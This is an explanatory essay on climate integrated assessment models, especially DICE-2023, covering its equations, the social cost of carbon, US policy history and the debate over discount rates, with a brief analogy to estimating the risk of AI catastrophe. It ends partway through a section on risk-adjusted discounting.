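# Climate integrated assessment models and expertise on AI catastrophe

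## What are integrated assessment models, and what makes a risk question composite?

An integrated assessment model (IAM) is a simplified mathematical description of the world that combines knowledge from two or more fields in one consistent framework. Researchers have built IAMs for acid rain and biodiversity loss, but most, including the best known, concern climate change. Bosetti (2021) explains in *Integrated Assessment Models for Climate Change* that IAMs include people and their activities, whereas ordinary climate models calculate how the climate system responds to a given path of emissions.

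Economists use one family of IAMs to estimate, in dollars, the harm from a single ton of carbon dioxide. Governments have used the figure to judge regulations, and some economists have attacked it as little more than a reflection of the modellers' own assumptions. The dispute matters beyond climate policy because many other important questions also cut across fields, including how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe.

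### Questions that no single field can settle

Pricing the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide requires estimating how long the gas stays in the atmosphere and how much warming it causes. Roughly half of an extra ton stays in the air for hundreds of years and a substantial share for much longer, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Economic Growth, Technological Change, and Climate Change* (2018), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics. The amount of warming is less certain. Weyant (2014), in *Integrated assessment of climate change*, notes that scientists do not know exactly how fast the deep ocean absorbs heat or how much sunlight the other products of combustion block. As a result, scientists could not easily tell from the temperature record at the time whether the climate was adjusting quickly to a small warming or slowly to a much larger one.

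Even if physicists closed both gaps, the price would still depend on what a warmer world does to crops, coasts and health, and on how well people adapt. It would also depend on how rich people are in 2150 and what they burn for energy, which requires a forecast of technology. And because much of the harm falls on people who are not yet born, it would depend on how heavily their losses should weigh against costs today. Measurement can't settle that weighting, because it is a view about what the living owe to later generations.

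A question of this sort is composite because its answer depends on claims from several fields, none of which settles it alone. A question can be hard without being composite. Checking a long proof may be very hard, but mathematicians can do it without help from other fields. Composite questions are common. Parson (1995), in *Integrated assessment and environmental policy making*, thinks that research from one field could in principle be enough to advise someone on a significant choice, but that this rarely happens in practice.

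A report that the US Congress commissioned in 1983 shows what can happen when nobody combines the findings of different fields. As Bosetti recounts, physical scientists wrote one part and economists, including Nordhaus, who later built DICE, wrote the other. Both groups agreed that burning fossil fuel was raising carbon dioxide and that temperatures would rise. The scientists argued for immediate action, while the economists stressed how little anyone knew about the effects on society and left open whether strict cuts made more sense than milder ones combined with adaptation. Each group may have reasoned well within its own field, but the report gave members of Congress two different answers about what to do.

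The chance of an AI catastrophe (say, AI systems killing a large part of humanity, or permanently taking control away from it) has the same form. An estimate depends on how fast the technology will advance and how very capable systems will behave when they act on their own, and machine-learning researchers have most to offer on these questions. But it also depends on whether competing companies and states will cut corners, whether regulators would notice trouble in time and act, and which outcomes are bad enough to count. Neither machine learning nor political science covers all of this. The pieces also affect one another. A serious accident might lead to rules that slow the technology down, much as climate damage slows the economy that produces the emissions. Unlike a climate cost estimate, the answer is a probability rather than a sum of money, and people have far fewer measurements to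 go on. Still, anyone who gives a number has combined several fields to get it, whether on paper or in their head.

### What joining the fields involves

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, developed the standard way of doing this for climate. His model has three modules, each of which represents one field or process and passes its output to the next. The first converts emissions into a concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, the second converts that concentration into warming, and the third, an economic module, calculates both the cost of the warming and how much people go on to emit. Those emissions then feed into the first module.

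An IAM keeps the paths of emissions and temperatures consistent with each other. A climate scientist working alone has to take a path of emissions from another source, an economist working alone has to take a path of temperatures, and those two paths may well be inconsistent. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences adds that consistency does not guarantee accurate forecasts.

Consistency also limits how much detail a model can include. Economists assume that people look ahead, so in their models how much a household saves today depends on the incomes and prices it expects for decades to come. The physical climate doesn't depend on expectations, so a climate model can step forward one period at a time. An economic model has to be solved for all periods together, and the difficulty grows very quickly with the number of quantities it tracks. A growth model combined with a full-scale climate model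 would be impossible to solve, so Nordhaus reduced the carbon cycle and the climate system to a few nearly linear equations that behave roughly as the large models do.

So whoever joins the fields must not only collect specialists' results but also decide which parts of each science the whole can do without, a judgement no specialist normally has to make. Parson expects most of the intellectual contribution of integrated assessment to come "at the joints", where researchers must make knowledge from one field usable in another. He also warns that forcing everything into one formal model can falsify what the specialists know, and that the final number may then depend as much on quirks of the algorithm as on any understanding of the parts.

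### Two kinds of model

The name "IAM" covers two rather different tools, and Bosetti notes that the shared name has often confused scholars and users alike.

Detailed process models represent energy systems and land use by region and sector. Many estimate physical results, such as lost crop growth, land under water or extra deaths from heat, without converting them into money. They are typically used to trace pathways, for example to find which investments in which technologies would hold warming to 2 °C at the lowest cost. An early example is IMAGE, which a Dutch public institute developed in 1990. It was the main source of the emission projections that climatologists used for the first two reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Nordhaus (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*, mentions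 models of this type with as many as half a million variables.

Cost-benefit models instead combine all the effects of warming into a single monetary figure and compare it with the cost of cutting emissions. Three of them dominate the field. Nordhaus and colleagues built DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. Richard Tol developed FUND, later with David Anthoff, and PAGE originated with Chris Hope at Cambridge. These models are small enough to run thousands of times with different inputs, and an outsider can read the whole model. The 2016 version of DICE has twelve equations describing behaviour, not counting accounting identities, and Nordhaus reports that a run covering a thousand years takes five seconds. Because the models are so small, they lack detail about regions and industries.

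The criticism that IAMs only return what their makers put in is aimed at cost-benefit IAMs, which are usually just called "IAMs" in that dispute. Very few people produced these models' estimates. Weyant cites a survey of the literature from 1980 to 2012 that found 27 studies with independent estimates of the harm from a ton of carbon. Nineteen of them came from successive versions of DICE, FUND and PAGE, and most of the other eight simplified or extended one of those three models. Agreement between published estimates is therefore weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests. The estimates also often disagree, by up to a factor of ten between models and also within a single model across plausible inputs.

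### The terms of the dispute

The cost-benefit models produce the social cost of carbon (SCC), which is the present value, in dollars, of the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. This differs from both the average harm per ton and the cost of avoiding a ton. To calculate the SCC, a modeller runs the model twice, once with an extra ton and once without, and adds up the difference in harm over the centuries that follow.

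The result therefore depends on the world in which the ton is emitted. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, put the SCC for 2020 at $66 if current policies continue, and at $50 if all countries adopt the policy the model ranks best. The same ton does less harm in the second case because the world is cooler by the time most of the damage occurs.

Calculating a present value requires a discount rate, the yearly rate at which analysts reduce future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. The reduction compounds, so $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as about $138 today at 2% a year, but less than $8 at 5%. There are two reasons to discount. The first is that people in the future will probably be richer, so losing a dollar will hurt them less. The second is the pure rate of time preference, which gives later welfare less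 weight only because it is later. Whether the second reason is a good one is an ethical question, although economists have often tried to infer the rate from the behaviour of savers and investors.

Climate sensitivity and the damage function describe how the harm comes about. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The full warming is delayed because the oceans take a long time to heat up. The latest version of DICE uses 3.0 °C, which Barrage and Nordhaus take from the centre of the IPCC's range. The damage function is the equation that turns a rise in temperature into a loss of economic output. It also includes deaths and the loss of things that people value but do not buy, which the modeller first converts into an equivalent loss of output.

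### From a working paper to an official price

Nordhaus's first model, published in 1975 and 1977, was more modest. It had a carbon cycle and a detailed account of energy demand, but no damage function, because nobody had yet added up the damages. It could only be used to find the cheapest way to keep carbon dioxide below a given limit. He developed DICE from about 1990 and published the first complete version in 1994. RICE, a version with separate regions, followed two years later. He adapted both to standard software, including Excel, so that other researchers could run and change them, which helps explain why DICE became the common reference point for admirers and critics.

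The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* traces official use of the SCC in the United States to a 2008 federal court ruling on fuel efficiency standards, after which the Environmental Protection Agency began to include the SCC in its analyses of regulations. In 2009 the Obama administration convened a working group of several agencies to agree on common figures. Its successor, the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases (2023), records that the group published its first estimates in 2010 and updated them in 2013 to reflect new versions of the models. In 2017, Nordhaus cited an official estimate that regulations using the SCC had more than $1 trillion in benefits.

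The number has changed with each administration. The journalist Lisa Friedman reports that it was $42 a ton under Obama, less than $5 in the first Trump administration, and $190 under Biden. It fell under Trump because officials decided to count mainly the harm inside the United States and to discount the future more steeply; new science had little to do with it. The second Trump administration abandoned a common figure in May 2025. The White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154 Entitled Unleashing American Energy* (2025) confirms that the working group no longer exists and that the federal government no longer maintains a uniform estimate. The idea survives at state level. *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* (Pope, October 2026) reported on a governor's new energy plan that includes language on it.

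Nordhaus shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics with Paul Romer, who worked on technological change. DW's *US duo wins Nobel Prize in Economic Sciences* quotes the citation, which honours the two for "integrating climate change and technological innovations into long-run macroeconomic analysis". The prize recognised this integration but did not certify any particular price, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences remarks that any conclusion the models yield about what ought to happen reflects assumptions about what matters.

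### Knowledge of the whole

Does a formal model that joins several fields give its builders knowledge of the whole that no specialist has, or does it only combine the specialists' guesses?

A builder of DICE might know that a ton costs $66 if the climate sensitivity, the damages and the discount rate take particular values. Builders plainly do know conditional claims like this, and some of them are hard to see from inside any one field. The drop from $66 to $50 under a better policy is a small example. A builder might also know, unconditionally, that a ton costs about $66. That would require good grounds for the inputs and for the equations that connect them, and critics such as the economist Robert Pindyck think the whole enterprise fails at this step.

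In 1995, Parson asked whether there are general skills of integration that carry over from one issue to another, or only "the mysteries of expert judgment". He leaned towards general skills, because he thought integration was largely a matter of methods for linking fields and only partly of knowledge of the fields themselves. If he is right, people who have modelled one composite question well should have a head start on the next, including questions about AI. But he also held that integration can show which gaps in knowledge matter most for a decision and cannot normally fill them. Weyant (2017) defends the models in similar terms in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, arguing that much of the uncertainty in their results comes from incomplete science and not from the way modellers build them. That is a fair reply to critics who blame the modellers,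 but it doesn't make the results more reliable.

A track record is also unlikely to settle the matter. Nobody will ever observe the harm from one particular ton, so the $66 estimate can never be checked against the actual harm. An AI catastrophe could be observed, but a single outcome is not enough to tell whether 5% or 30% was the better estimate beforehand.

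## How does DICE put a price on a ton of carbon dioxide?

The $66 estimate comes from DICE-2023, the latest version of Nordhaus's model. Barrage and Nordhaus set it out in fifteen main equations, not counting accounting identities. Most of these describe how economic output produces emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming reduces output. The rest give the cost of cutting emissions and a rule for comparing how well people live in different centuries. The model treats the world as a single economy and runs from 2020 in five-year steps.

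### From output to emissions

The loop starts with an equation that growth economists have long used for whole economies:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Y is the world's yearly output before losses from climate change. K is the stock of capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is the population, which also serves as the workforce. A is productivity, or how much the economy gets out of a given amount of capital and labour. The exponents mean that 10% more capital raises output by about 3%, and 10% more workers raise it by about 7%. Of these inputs, only capital depends on the rest of the model. Population follows United Nations projections from 7.75 billion in 2020 towards a limit of 10.8 billion, and Barrage and Nordhaus take the path of productivity from published growth forecasts.

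The next equation, from energy economics, turns output into emissions:

E = (σ × Y + land emissions) × (1 − μ)

Here σ (sigma) is carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide that industry releases per dollar of output without climate policy. The control rate μ (mu) is the share of emissions that policy prevents. In 2020, σ is 0.291 kilograms per dollar, so with output of about $135 trillion, industry would emit 39 billion tons. Clearing forests and other land uses would add 5.9 billion. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that existing policies prevent 5% of the total, which leaves about 43 billion tons.

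Carbon intensity falls by 1.5% a year at first, whatever governments do, so emissions rise only if output grows faster than that. DICE uses a separate equation for methane and most other greenhouse gases but applies the same control rate, μ, to them. A policy that halves carbon dioxide emissions in DICE therefore also halves methane from cattle, which may be optimistic.

### From emissions to warming

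The carbon cycle comes from earth science. Allan, Arias and colleagues, in *Summary for Policymakers*, part of the IPCC's sixth assessment, report that land and oceans have absorbed about 56% of each year's emissions for the past six decades. But the carbon that stays in the air does not leave at a single steady rate, so DICE-2023 divides it among four reservoirs that empty at different speeds:

change in Rᵢ = ξᵢ × E − Rᵢ ÷ (α × τᵢ)

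Rᵢ is the carbon in reservoir i, ξᵢ (xi) is the share of new emissions that enters it, and τᵢ (tau) measures how many years it takes to drain. The sum of the four reservoirs is the carbon in the air above its 1765 level. Climate scientists chose these reservoirs because four such equations can reproduce the behaviour of much larger models. The reservoirs do not correspond to real places, and a reservoir can even hold a negative amount of carbon.

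The factor α (alpha) accounts for saturation. As land and oceans take up more carbon and the world warms, they absorb a smaller share of further emissions, so α rises and every reservoir drains more slowly. Barrage and Nordhaus cite a comparison of full carbon-cycle models in which 30% of a sudden release of 100 billion tons of carbon was still in the air a century later, compared with 70% of a release of 5,000 billion tons. Earlier versions of DICE left this effect out. The new module closely matches past concentrations and small releases but does poorly on the very large release. Small releases matter most for pricing one more ton, but the module would be a poor guide to a future in which people burned nearly all the fossil fuel there is.

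Atmospheric physics supplies the next step, from carbon in the air to the extra energy that it traps:

F = 3.93 × log₂(M ÷ M₁₇₆₅) + the effect of other gases

F is radiative forcing, measured in watts per square metre of the earth's surface. M is the carbon in the atmosphere, which stood at 588 billion tons before industrialisation. Because the formula uses a logarithm to base 2, every doubling of M adds 3.93 watts, and each further ton traps slightly less energy than the one before. Allan and colleagues report that carbon dioxide rose by 47% between 1750 and 2019, which corresponds to about 2.2 watts.

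The last climate equations turn forcing into warming. To reproduce the delay that the oceans cause, DICE-2023 splits the temperature rise T into a slow part, governed by the deep ocean, and a fast part, governed by the upper ocean. The slow part follows this equation:

T₁(next) = T₁(now) × e^(−5/236) + 0.324 × F × (1 − e^(−5/236))

The fast part has the same form, with 4.07 in place of 236 and 0.440 in place of 0.324. Each part moves towards a final value, 0.324 × F for the slow part and 0.440 × F for the fast part. In five years, the slow part covers about 2% of the remaining distance and the fast part covers 71%.

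Suppose carbon dioxide doubles overnight and stays at that level. The eventual warming is 3.93 × (0.324 + 0.440) = 3.0 °C, which is the model's climate sensitivity. The fast part adds 1.7 °C within a couple of decades. The slow part eventually adds another 1.3 °C, but only about a third of that occurs in the first hundred years, so the world is 2.2 °C warmer by then. Treating that as the final warming would underestimate climate sensitivity by more than a quarter.

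### From warming back to output

The damage function takes the calculation back to economics:

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

Ω (omega) is the share of output lost in a year. At 3 °C the loss is 0.003467 × 3² = 0.031, or 3.1% of output. Because the temperature is squared, each degree of warming costs more than the last. The first costs about 0.3% of output and the fourth about 2.4%.

This short equation represents all the effects of a warmer climate on people. It uses only the current global average temperature, so 3 °C of warming does the same damage whether the world reached it in fifty years or five hundred. At a given temperature, the loss is a fixed share of output, so a world twice as rich loses twice as many dollars. Barrage and Nordhaus fitted the coefficient to damage studies covering warming of up to about 4 °C. They warn against using it beyond that and call the damage module "highly uncertain".

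Cutting emissions also costs money. The equation for this cost summarises detailed models of energy systems:

Λ = θ × μ^2.6

Λ (lambda) is the share of output spent on cutting emissions, and θ (theta) is the share it would take to eliminate them completely, which is 10.9% in 2020. Because of the exponent, each additional cut costs more than the one before. Preventing half of emissions in 2020 would cost about 1.8% of output, a sixth of the cost of preventing all of them. Barrage and Nordhaus assume that θ falls to 2.7% by 2100 as clean technology improves and producing each dollar of output emits less carbon. They base θ on the price of a "backstop", a set of technologies that could replace all fossil fuels. They set that price at $515 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided in 2050.

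What remains after both deductions is net output:

Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × Y

People consume part of Q and invest the rest. Investment adds to the capital stock, some of the old capital wears out, and the new total goes into the output equation five years later. Warming has a lasting effect on the economy only because a poorer world invests less and so has a little less capital in the next period. It never slows productivity growth, because the model fixes productivity's path in advance.

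### What the planner chooses

Up to this point the equations describe what follows from a given amount of saving and a given control rate. To choose between possible futures, DICE needs a measure of how good each one is, and welfare economics provides it:

W = sum over all periods of L × Π × c^(1−φ) ÷ (1−φ)

W is total welfare and c is consumption per person. The exponent φ (phi) sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If φ were 1, an extra dollar would be worth half as much to someone twice as rich. Π (pi), the weight on each period, combines the pure rate of time preference with two adjustments new in DICE-2023, one for uncertainty about future growth and one for the riskiness of investments in climate protection. The SCC is very sensitive to the resulting discount rate, which starts at about 4.5% a year and then declines.

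*Climate Change through the Lens of Macroeconomic Modeling* (Fernández-Villaverde, Gillingham and Scheidegger, 2024) uses DICE-2023 as its standard example of an IAM and presents it as a problem for a hypothetical planner who controls the whole world economy and knows all the equations. In each period, the planner chooses how much to save and how far to cut emissions. Barrage and Nordhaus simulate five centuries in their standard run, so the planner must choose around 200 numbers. A computer searches for the set that makes W as large as possible.

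People can consume a dollar of this year's output, invest it in capital that will raise later output, or spend it on cutting emissions, which will reduce later damage. If one use adds more to welfare than another, the planner can improve the plan by moving money to it, so under the best plan the last dollar put to each use adds the same amount to welfare. The planner therefore cuts emissions until preventing one more ton costs as much as the harm that ton would do.

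In the abatement equation, when the planner prevents a share μ of emissions, the last ton prevented costs the backstop price times μ^1.6. On the best path, μ is 39% in 2050 and the backstop price is $515, so the last ton costs $515 × 0.39^1.6, or about $114. Barrage and Nordhaus report a carbon price of $115. The SCC for the same year is slightly higher, at $125, probably because the planner must cut all greenhouse gases at the same rate, so the carbon price reflects the whole mixture.

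Nobody holds the planner's position. In their 2023 working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus explain that maximising welfare can be read either as a way to simulate competitive markets, in which people save for the future without any planner, or as a standard for judging policies. The first reading fits the run for current policy, in which saving is the only choice and emissions cuts follow a carbon price of $6 a ton that rises by 2.5% a year. The second fits the run with the best policy. Barrage and Nordhaus add that they do not defend the existing distribution of income as desirable, just as a marine biologist does not judge what whales eat. That comparison works for the first reading but is harder to accept for the second, because a plan can only be "best" by some standard of what is good.

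### The price of one more ton

With a measure of welfare in place, the SCC has an exact definition:

SCC = −(∂W/∂E) ÷ (∂W/∂C)

The symbol ∂ marks a derivative, the rate at which one quantity changes when another changes by a very small amount. The top line is the welfare lost when people emit slightly more in a given year, and the bottom line is the welfare gained when they consume slightly more in the same year. Welfare has no natural unit, but dividing the top line by the bottom cancels whatever unit is used and leaves dollars per ton. Modellers can approximate this ratio by comparing two runs of the model, but in practice they need only one, because the program that finds the best plan also calculates both derivatives.

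A calculation much simpler than a DICE run illustrates where a price of this size comes from. It assumes that the world stays 2 °C warmer than before industrialisation, that output is $200 trillion a year forever, and that the discount rate is 3%.

The figure for warming per ton comes from climate science. Each additional ton of carbon dioxide traps less energy than the one before but stays in the air longer. These two effects roughly cancel, so warming rises almost in a straight line with total emissions. Allan and colleagues estimate 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tons of carbon dioxide, or 0.45 trillionths of a degree per ton.

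At 2 °C of warming, the slope of the damage function is 2 × 0.003467 × 2 = 0.0139, so a further degree would cost about 1.4% of output, or $2.8 trillion a year. A single ton adds 0.45 trillionths of a degree, which causes about $1.25 of damage a year. If that loss continues forever, its present value at a 3% discount rate is $1.25 ÷ 0.03, or about $42.

The calculation multiplies its factors together, so an error in any one of them causes the same percentage error in the price, however well the others are known. The IPCC's likely range for warming is 0.27 to 0.63 °C per 1,000 billion tons, and that range alone moves the price from $25 to $58. Doubling the damage coefficient would double the price. The price would be $62 if the world were 3 °C warmer instead of 2 °C, or if it stayed at 2 °C while output grew by 1% a year. DICE replaces each of these constants with a path that changes over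 time and depends on the others. Its discount rate starts above 3%, which lowers the price, but output and temperature keep rising, which raises it. The simple version comes fairly close to the DICE figures partly by luck.

### The published results

Barrage and Nordhaus ran the model under several policies. "Paris extended" assumes that countries meet the pledges they had made by mid-2022 under the 2015 Paris agreement, then keep tightening their policies at a modest pace. In the 2 °C run, the planner maximises welfare while keeping warming within that limit. Some figures in the table come from the official output, as reproduced in DICEModel.jl's *DICE2023 (single region) Results*.

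| | Current policy | Paris extended | Best policy | 2 °C limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions prevented in 2050 | 10% | 27% | 39% | 55% |
| Emissions prevented in 2100 | 22% | 57% | 84% | 99% |
| Carbon dioxide in 2100 (parts per million) | 775 | 652 | 569 | 475 |
| Warming in 2100 | 3.6 °C | 3.0 °C | 2.6 °C | 2.0 °C |
| Loss of output from warming in 2100 | 4.4% | 3.1% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| SCC for 2020 | $66 | $61 | $50 | $75 |
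| Gain over current policy (present value) | – | $85 trillion | $120 trillion | $107 trillion |

The price is $50 on the best path and $66 on the current path. Much of that gap arises because the best path leads to a cooler world, where an extra degree in 2100 would cost about 1.8% of output instead of 2.5%. Under the 2 °C limit the world is cooler still, but the price is $75 because an extra ton has to be offset by an expensive cut elsewhere, and the price includes the cost of that cut as well as the harm from warming. With a limit of 1.5 °C, the price reaches $3,557, in a run that Barrage and Nordhaus regard as infeasible.

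The last row of the table shows that the best policy is worth $120 trillion more than current policy, but only about $12 trillion more than the 2 °C limit, out of a total of more than $6,500 trillion. Small changes in the assumptions can therefore shift the best temperature a long way. With a discount rate of 2%, or with damages three times as high, the 2 °C target also passes the cost-benefit test. The model supports the claim that current policy is too weak much more strongly than the claim that 2.6 °C is the right amount of warming.

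All the runs with stronger policy assume that every country takes part and charges the same carbon price. Barrage and Nordhaus do limit how fast the control rate can rise, to at most 12 percentage points every five years. On the best path, the rate rises at this maximum from the start and reaches 24% in 2030, the same as under the 2 °C limit. For the first decade, the plan therefore reflects the modellers' view of how fast the world can move more than any weighing of costs and benefits.

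DICEModel.jl, an open-source package, solves DICE-2023 with different software, which helps test whether the official results follow from the equations. Its emissions, concentrations and temperatures match the official ones almost exactly, as does its SCC for 2025 ($78 under current policy) and 2050 ($175). For 2020, though, it gives $21 where the official figure is $66, and the package's documentation lists this as a problem still to be checked. Because the later years agree, the cause is probably how the two programs treat the first period, not the economics or the climate science. The 2025 figure is therefore safer to quote, although the $66 figure is better known.

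### What the modellers fix in advance

Economists call an input to a model exogenous when nothing in the model can change it. The most important exogenous input in DICE is productivity growth, which determines how much the world emits, how much output there is to lose, and how rich the people who suffer the losses will be.

Forecasters have a poor record on economic output. The 2023 working paper compares the versions of DICE since 1992. The original model projected the 2015 concentration of carbon dioxide almost exactly, at 399 parts per million against 402, although its projection of industrial emissions was too high. But Barrage and Nordhaus call the history of its output projections "a complete disaster". Part of the change in those projections came from a new way of converting currencies. The rest came from forecasters' views of growth, which were commonly gloomy in the 1980s but much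 more confident by the late 2010s.

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, tested what happens when growth is no longer fixed by adding an artificial intelligence sector to DICE-2023. The sector raises productivity, automates tasks and helps people adapt to a warmer climate, but it also uses a lot of energy. In one case, AI matters about as much as earlier information technology did, and income per person grows by 2.1% a year, compared with 1.8% in 2100 in DICE without AI. In the other, AI brings a new industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1% a year in 2100.

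Under current policy, the industrial revolution case raises the SCC for 2050 from $166 to $425. The modest case lowers it to $126, but only because of the help with adaptation. Without that help it would be $171, close to the original $166. The climate equations are the same in every case, so a climate scientist who knew the physics perfectly would still need a view on the future of the economy to choose between $166 and $425.

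Technical change in energy is exogenous too. Clean technology gets cheaper at a fixed rate whether or not anyone taxes carbon. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge overwhelming evidence that inventors respond to prices and regulations, but think economists understand the relationship too poorly to model it well. Leaving it out probably makes strong policies look more expensive than they would be, because a high carbon price in DICE reduces emissions but doesn't lead to discoveries that would make later cuts cheaper.

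The modeller chooses the climate policy in DICE, and no government in the model tightens it after a disastrous flood or drops a carbon tax after losing an election. The current-policy run is therefore a poor forecast, because people who saw the warming it projects would almost certainly react. The best-policy run errs in the opposite direction. In the working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus ask whether real climate policy will cover 90% of emissions or 30%, and say they know which direction this will push their results but not how far.

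Finally, DICE has only one good and one region. It treats food, housing and computers as the same product, and in effect includes most things that money cannot buy, such as health or a familiar landscape, so enough extra output of any kind can make up for a lost harvest. The welfare equation also uses average consumption for the whole world. Losing $1,000 therefore counts the same for someone in Bangladesh as for someone in Norway, even though the equation assumes that a dollar matters more to someone who has less. The planner can apply that assumption only across generations, not among people alive at the same time.

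## How much of the answer depends on the discount rate?

The discount rate in DICE-2023 starts at about 4.5%, whereas the economist Nicholas Stern used a central rate of 1.4% in the 2006 review of climate change he led for the British government. The gap comes from different views about markets and about what people owe to later generations, so better climate science would not have closed it.

### The Ramsey rule

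Economists usually build the rate from a formula that Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, published in 1928. It follows from the welfare equation in DICE, in which an extra dollar adds c^(−φ) to the welfare of someone who consumes c dollars a year. If consumption per person grows at a rate g, people t years from now will consume e^(gt) times as much as people today, and an extra dollar will do them only e^(−φgt) times as much good. The pure rate of time preference, written ρ (rho), reduces the weight on their welfare by a further e^(−ρt). Multiplying the two factors gives e^(−(ρ + φg)t), which is what a constant discount rate of ρ + φg would produce:

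r = ρ + φ × g

With ρ at 1%, φ at 1 and growth of 2% a year, the discount rate is 3%. After a century of such growth, people are about seven times as rich, so an extra dollar does them about a seventh as much good as it does people today. Applying the pure rate, ρ, as well reduces that dollar's weight to about a twentieth of a dollar's today.

Growth is an empirical question, even if nobody can forecast it well for a hundred years, while the pure rate is mainly an ethical one. The exponent φ is harder to classify. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) points out that economists use it to represent very different things, including people's dislike of risk and a society's dislike of inequality. Researchers can try to measure how people behave towards risk, but how much anyone should mind inequality between generations is a moral question, and the rule uses one number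 for both. Values in the literature range from 0.5 to 4, and at 2% growth that range alone changes the discount rate by seven percentage points.

A high φ gives more weight to the poor, but if growth continues, people alive today are poorer than those who will be alive in 2150. Someone who cares a lot about equality may therefore end up giving climate damage in 2150 less weight.

In the rule, r is also the return on capital. If machines and buildings earned more than ρ + φg, people would gain by saving more, and they would keep saving more until the two sides were equal. An economist can therefore start with the returns that investors earn, as Nordhaus did, or with a view about ρ and φ, as Stern did.

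### From 1% to 5%

Barrage and Nordhaus ran DICE-2023 at five constant discount rates. The table lists the resulting carbon prices alongside the present value of a single loss a century from now.

| Discount rate | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value today of $1,000 of harm in 100 years | $370 | $138 | $52 | $20 | $7.60 |
| SCC for 2020 | $485 | $176 | $87 | $49 | $32 |

The price at 1% is fifteen times the price at 5%. The value of the distant loss varies more, by a factor of almost fifty. The price varies less because some of the harm from a ton comes sooner, when the rate matters less. For example, a loss of $1,000 in twenty years counts as $820 at 1% and $377 at 5%.

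A fivefold change in the rate has a fifteenfold effect on the price because the yearly harm grows. If the harm were constant, the price would be the harm divided by the rate, and going from 5% to 1% would multiply it by only five. But in DICE both output and temperature rise, so the harm grows, which offsets part of the discounting. If it grew by 0.7% a year, that growth would be subtracted from each rate, so the harm would be divided by 4.3% or 0.3%, and the two prices would differ by a factor of about fourteen. A planner with a lower rate also saves more, which raises output and emissions in the early years.

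Few other inputs affect the answer as much as the discount rate does. When Barrage and Nordhaus tripled the damage coefficient, the social cost of carbon for 2020 roughly doubled, from the standard $66 to $124. A simple estimate varies by a similar factor across the IPCC's likely range for warming per ton.

Barrage and Nordhaus also compared their prices with several others, including the Environmental Protection Agency's 2022 draft and estimates from a newer model called GIVE. They were surprised to find the estimates "quite close" once they allowed for the discount rate. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, makes the same point with older figures. Nordhaus got $11 a ton from DICE in 2011, while Stern's results from PAGE implied more than $200. Pindyck attributes the difference mainly to the discount rate and calls the model itself almost a distraction.

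This agreement between models is not strong evidence that they are right. One of the estimates in the comparison uses a damage module from the agency's own work, so it is hardly independent of the agency's figure. Modellers who rely on the same climate science and similar damage studies will also tend to agree even where those studies are wrong. Older models differed far more, so the agreement may hold only for recent models at their central settings.

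### Markets or ethics

At Stern's discount rate of 1.4%, $1,000 of harm a century from now counts as about $249 today. At 4.5%, the long-term rate that Nordhaus used in 2008, it counts as about $12.

The best argument for the higher figure is that money spent on the climate could have earned a return elsewhere. If capital earns 4.5% a year, $12 invested now will grow to about $1,000 in a century. A government that spends $249 to prevent $1,000 of harm could have invested that money and left the same people about $20,000. On this view, a low rate leaves future people worse off because it leads governments to choose poor investments on their behalf. Nordhaus also objected to experts setting the rate for the whole world by their own ethics, which he called "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire".

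The argument holds only if someone makes the investment and passes on the proceeds. No government keeps a fund for the people warming will harm, many of whom will live in other countries. If people today consume a little more instead of cutting emissions, future people get neither the safer climate nor the $20,000.

It is also unclear what we can infer about obligations to others from market returns, because savers mostly decide how to spread consumption over their own lives and their children's. *Discounting Nordhaus* adds an objection from classical growth theory. In that theory, capitalists do the saving, so an economist who infers the planner's preferences from the return on capital gives the planner the preferences of capital owners. There are also several market rates to choose from. Drupp and colleagues cite average returns since 1900, after inflation, of 0.8% on short-term government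 bills and 1.8% on government bonds, both far below 4.5%.

Stern's case begins with impartiality. At a pure rate of 1.5%, suffering a hundred years from now counts less than a quarter as much as the same suffering today, even if the person suffering is no richer. Ramsey thought such discounting ethically indefensible. The Stern Review set the pure rate at 0.1%, to allow for the chance that humanity does not survive, and the rest of its 1.4% discount rate came from growth. In his lecture *The Economics of Climate Change*, Stern (2008) added that climate policy means choosing between radically different paths for the world, so economists cannot rely only on methods designed for small changes. Market returns show how people trade small sums on the path they are already on, but they are much weaker evidence about how to choose between that path and a very different one.

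But if the pure rate is close to zero, every later generation counts almost as much as the present one, and there are so many of them that any investment with a decent return seems to justify a sacrifice now. People today may then have to give up a large part of their income for descendants who will be richer than they are. Anyone who accepts the low rate for carbon should also accept it for roads and pensions, and few governments save on that scale. A higher φ reduces the saving required, but it also gives climate damage less weight.

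Stern thinks estimates of the damage per ton are too sensitive to ethical and structural assumptions, and calls them "a very weak foundation for policy". He would instead set a limit on greenhouse gases based on the risks, and then find the carbon price that meets it, which he put at $30 a ton or more up to 2030. Someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, but they wouldn't need a single rate for weighing losses in 2150 against costs today.

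### Adjusting for risk

The dispute looks different in the latest version of DICE. Barrage and Nordhaus start with a riskless return of 2% a year and add half of the 5% premium they assume for economy-wide risk, which gives a discount rate of 4.5%.

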